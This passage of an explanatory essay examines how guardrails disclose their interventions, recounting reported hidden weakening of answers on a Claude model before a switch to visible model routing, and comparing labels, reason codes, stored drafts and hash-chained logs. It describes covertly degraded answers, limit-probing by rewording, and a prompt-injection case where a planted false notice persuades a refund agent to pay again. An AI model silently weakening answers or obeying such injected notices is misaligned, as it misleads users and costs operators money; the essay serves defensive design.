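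Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. She also reports that researchers reacted angrily, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Because Anthropic did not mark the weakened answers, anyone working in the field had reason to doubt every disappointing answer, including the many that the safeguard had not changed.

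This safeguard is closer to silent correction than model switching is, because the chosen model appears to answer normally while an intervention changes what it writes. But there was no finished draft to compare with the result. The safeguard was also meant to make the answer less useful, whereas a rewriter is supposed to keep as much of the answer as the policy allows.

Anthropic apologised and announced a change within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its message to developers. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, users would see this every time, and API programs would receive a reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has a June 11 changelog entry about the safeguard, and the revised text describes a visible switch to an Opus model instead of hidden weakening.

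Making the restriction visible settled only part of the dispute. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on this kind of research altogether. Some of the critics Goldman quotes also objected to Anthropic using its best model for research while limiting how others could use it, and a notice doesn't address that objection.

### The case for saying less

When Anthropic reversed its policy, it explained why it had chosen secrecy. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

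An attacker who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice disappears. Numerical limits are easy to find this way. For example, an attacker who always tries the midpoint of the remaining range needs ten attempts to locate a refund limit between 0 and 1,000 to within 1.

Often, however, the rewritten output reveals as much as a notice would. An attacker who asks for 900 and receives 500 learns the limit at the first attempt. Secrecy protects the boundary better when the attacker can't easily judge the output, for example when it is advice on training a large model that would take weeks to test. But honest users can't easily judge that advice either, so secrecy harms them most in the same cases where it is useful against attackers.

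There are other ways to discourage probing. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that the company charges for some requests even if a safeguard stops them before the model produces anything. The charges apply to requests blocked in the categories of biology, distillation and frontier model development, and Anthropic says they are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. Honest users whose requests are blocked by mistake also pay, although Anthropic says these categories have its lowest false positive rates.

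Visible safeguards also have drawbacks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might experience more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. But when a false positive is visible, users can object, rephrase the request or go elsewhere. Nobody outside the company could check the claim that the hidden safeguard made very few mistakes.

Another argument for saying less is that notices distract people. If a banner appears every time a guardrail removes a phone number, users may learn to ignore banners, including the one about a dangerous dose. This is a reason to match the notice to the change, with a small mark where the guardrail removed a number and a prominent message where it replaced advice. A guardrail that rarely intervenes also seems unlikely to interrupt users constantly. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in fewer than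 5% of sessions on average.

Telling people about a rewrite is harder when the removed content is sensitive, because the notice can reveal it. A notice that the guardrail "removed instructions to mix bleach with vinegar" contains the instructions. An operator can avoid this by naming only the rule, such as "dangerous household advice", but with personal data even the rule's name may reveal too much. If a shop's agent forwards a complaint with the note "health information removed", the reader learns that the customer mentioned her health.

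In such cases an operator could put the same general statement on every output. The workplace messaging service Slack gives a similar warning in its documentation, saying that it may modify or block requests and generated content that fail its safety checks. Readers can't tell from such a statement whether the guardrail changed a particular message, so it wouldn't help the nurse, who needs to know that about the answer in front of her.

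### Who learns what from each kind of disclosure

No single method informs the user, the agent and the operator equally well.

| Method | What the user learns | What the agent learns | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statement in the documentation | Changes are possible | Nothing | Nothing about particular cases |
| Visible label | This answer changed, and perhaps why | Nothing, unless the label enters its history | Nothing, unless the system counts labels |
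| Message to the agent | Whatever the agent passes on | What ran in place of its call | Nothing, unless the system stores the message |
| Reason code | Whatever the application displays | Whatever the application passes on | Which rule applied, in a form that software can count |
| Stored original with the differences marked | The exact change, if the operator grants access | Usually nothing | The exact change |
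| Tamper-evident log | Usually nothing directly | Nothing | Whether someone altered the record later, which an outside auditor can also check |

Anthropic's current design shows users a notice explaining that the model has switched and labels the response with the name of the model that answered. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next. Because the checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, a request can trigger one through text the user never typed. A label without an explanation would leave users guessing what they had done wrong.

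The position of the label on a rewritten answer also matters. If the guardrail replaced one of six paragraphs about mould, a mark beside that paragraph would show readers which part didn't come from the model, while a notice above all six would make them doubt the five it left alone.

In the refund example, the payment tool's reply to the agent could include the amount requested (900), the amount paid (500), the rule that caused the difference, and that a manager can approve the remaining 400. The agent has to receive this reply before it tells the customer anything. The reply also has to be hard to imitate. Otherwise, an attacker could use prompt injection to plant a false notice that "the guardrail reduced your last refund by mistake" and persuade the agent to pay again.

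Agents tend to repeat what they read. In a demonstration of AEGIS, a guardrail for tool calls (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), the system rejected a request and the agent told the user why. That helps an honest customer, but an attacker may read the same explanation, so operators should write every message to the agent with that in mind.

**Reason codes** are short labels intended for software. A user on an OpenAI forum page, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes documentation under which the API returns the error code "cyber_policy" if OpenAI has temporarily revoked an account's access to the model. When Anthropic's API blocks a request, it instead returns status 200 with a reason for stopping, unless the developer has set up a fallback model. On the web, 200 normally means success, so a program that checks only the status could treat a blocked request as completed. Developers see a reason code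 only if they write software to read it, and their users learn of the block only if that software displays it.

Keeping each draft beside its rewrite lets an operator investigate complaints, count unsafe drafts and find needless edits. But the store then contains everything the guardrail was supposed to remove, including personal data and dangerous instructions, so the operator needs to limit who can access it and how long it is kept. Anthropic retains all traffic for its most capable models for 30 days, then deletes it in almost all cases, and logs each time a person accesses it. One stated purpose of retaining the data is to find false positives. Similar limits would suit a store of drafts that a guardrail has rewritten.

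Steering intervenes before the text exists, so there is no original to store. For a sample of requests, an operator could run the model again without steering and compare the two answers. But language models usually choose words partly at random, so some of the differences would come from chance rather than the guardrail.

**Tamper-evident logs.** An ordinary log is a file, and anyone with the right access can edit it afterwards. AEGIS signs each record with a cryptographic key that belongs to the agent, and links the records through hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The fingerprint of record n is

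Hₙ = SHA-256(dataₙ ‖ Hₙ₋₁),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means that the two pieces of data are joined. If someone later changes a recorded request from 900 to 500, the fingerprint of that record changes and no longer fits the one after it. An auditor can find the break by recalculating the chain.

AEGIS allows a call, blocks it or holds it for human review, so it has no rewrites to record. A rewriting guardrail would have to log both versions of each call, along with the rule and the assessor's verdict. If it logged only the 500 that the tool paid, the chain would preserve a misleading record.

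The chain also can't show that the log is complete. AEGIS doesn't cover calls that bypass its interception, and someone who controls the signing keys could alter a record and rebuild the chain from that point. The operator can guard against rebuilding by regularly giving the latest fingerprint to an outside party, who will notice if the chain no longer contains it.

For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to keep audit logs and to stop an action if the system that reviews it is unavailable. A rewriting guardrail could similarly hold the refund until it has stored both the 900 and the 500.
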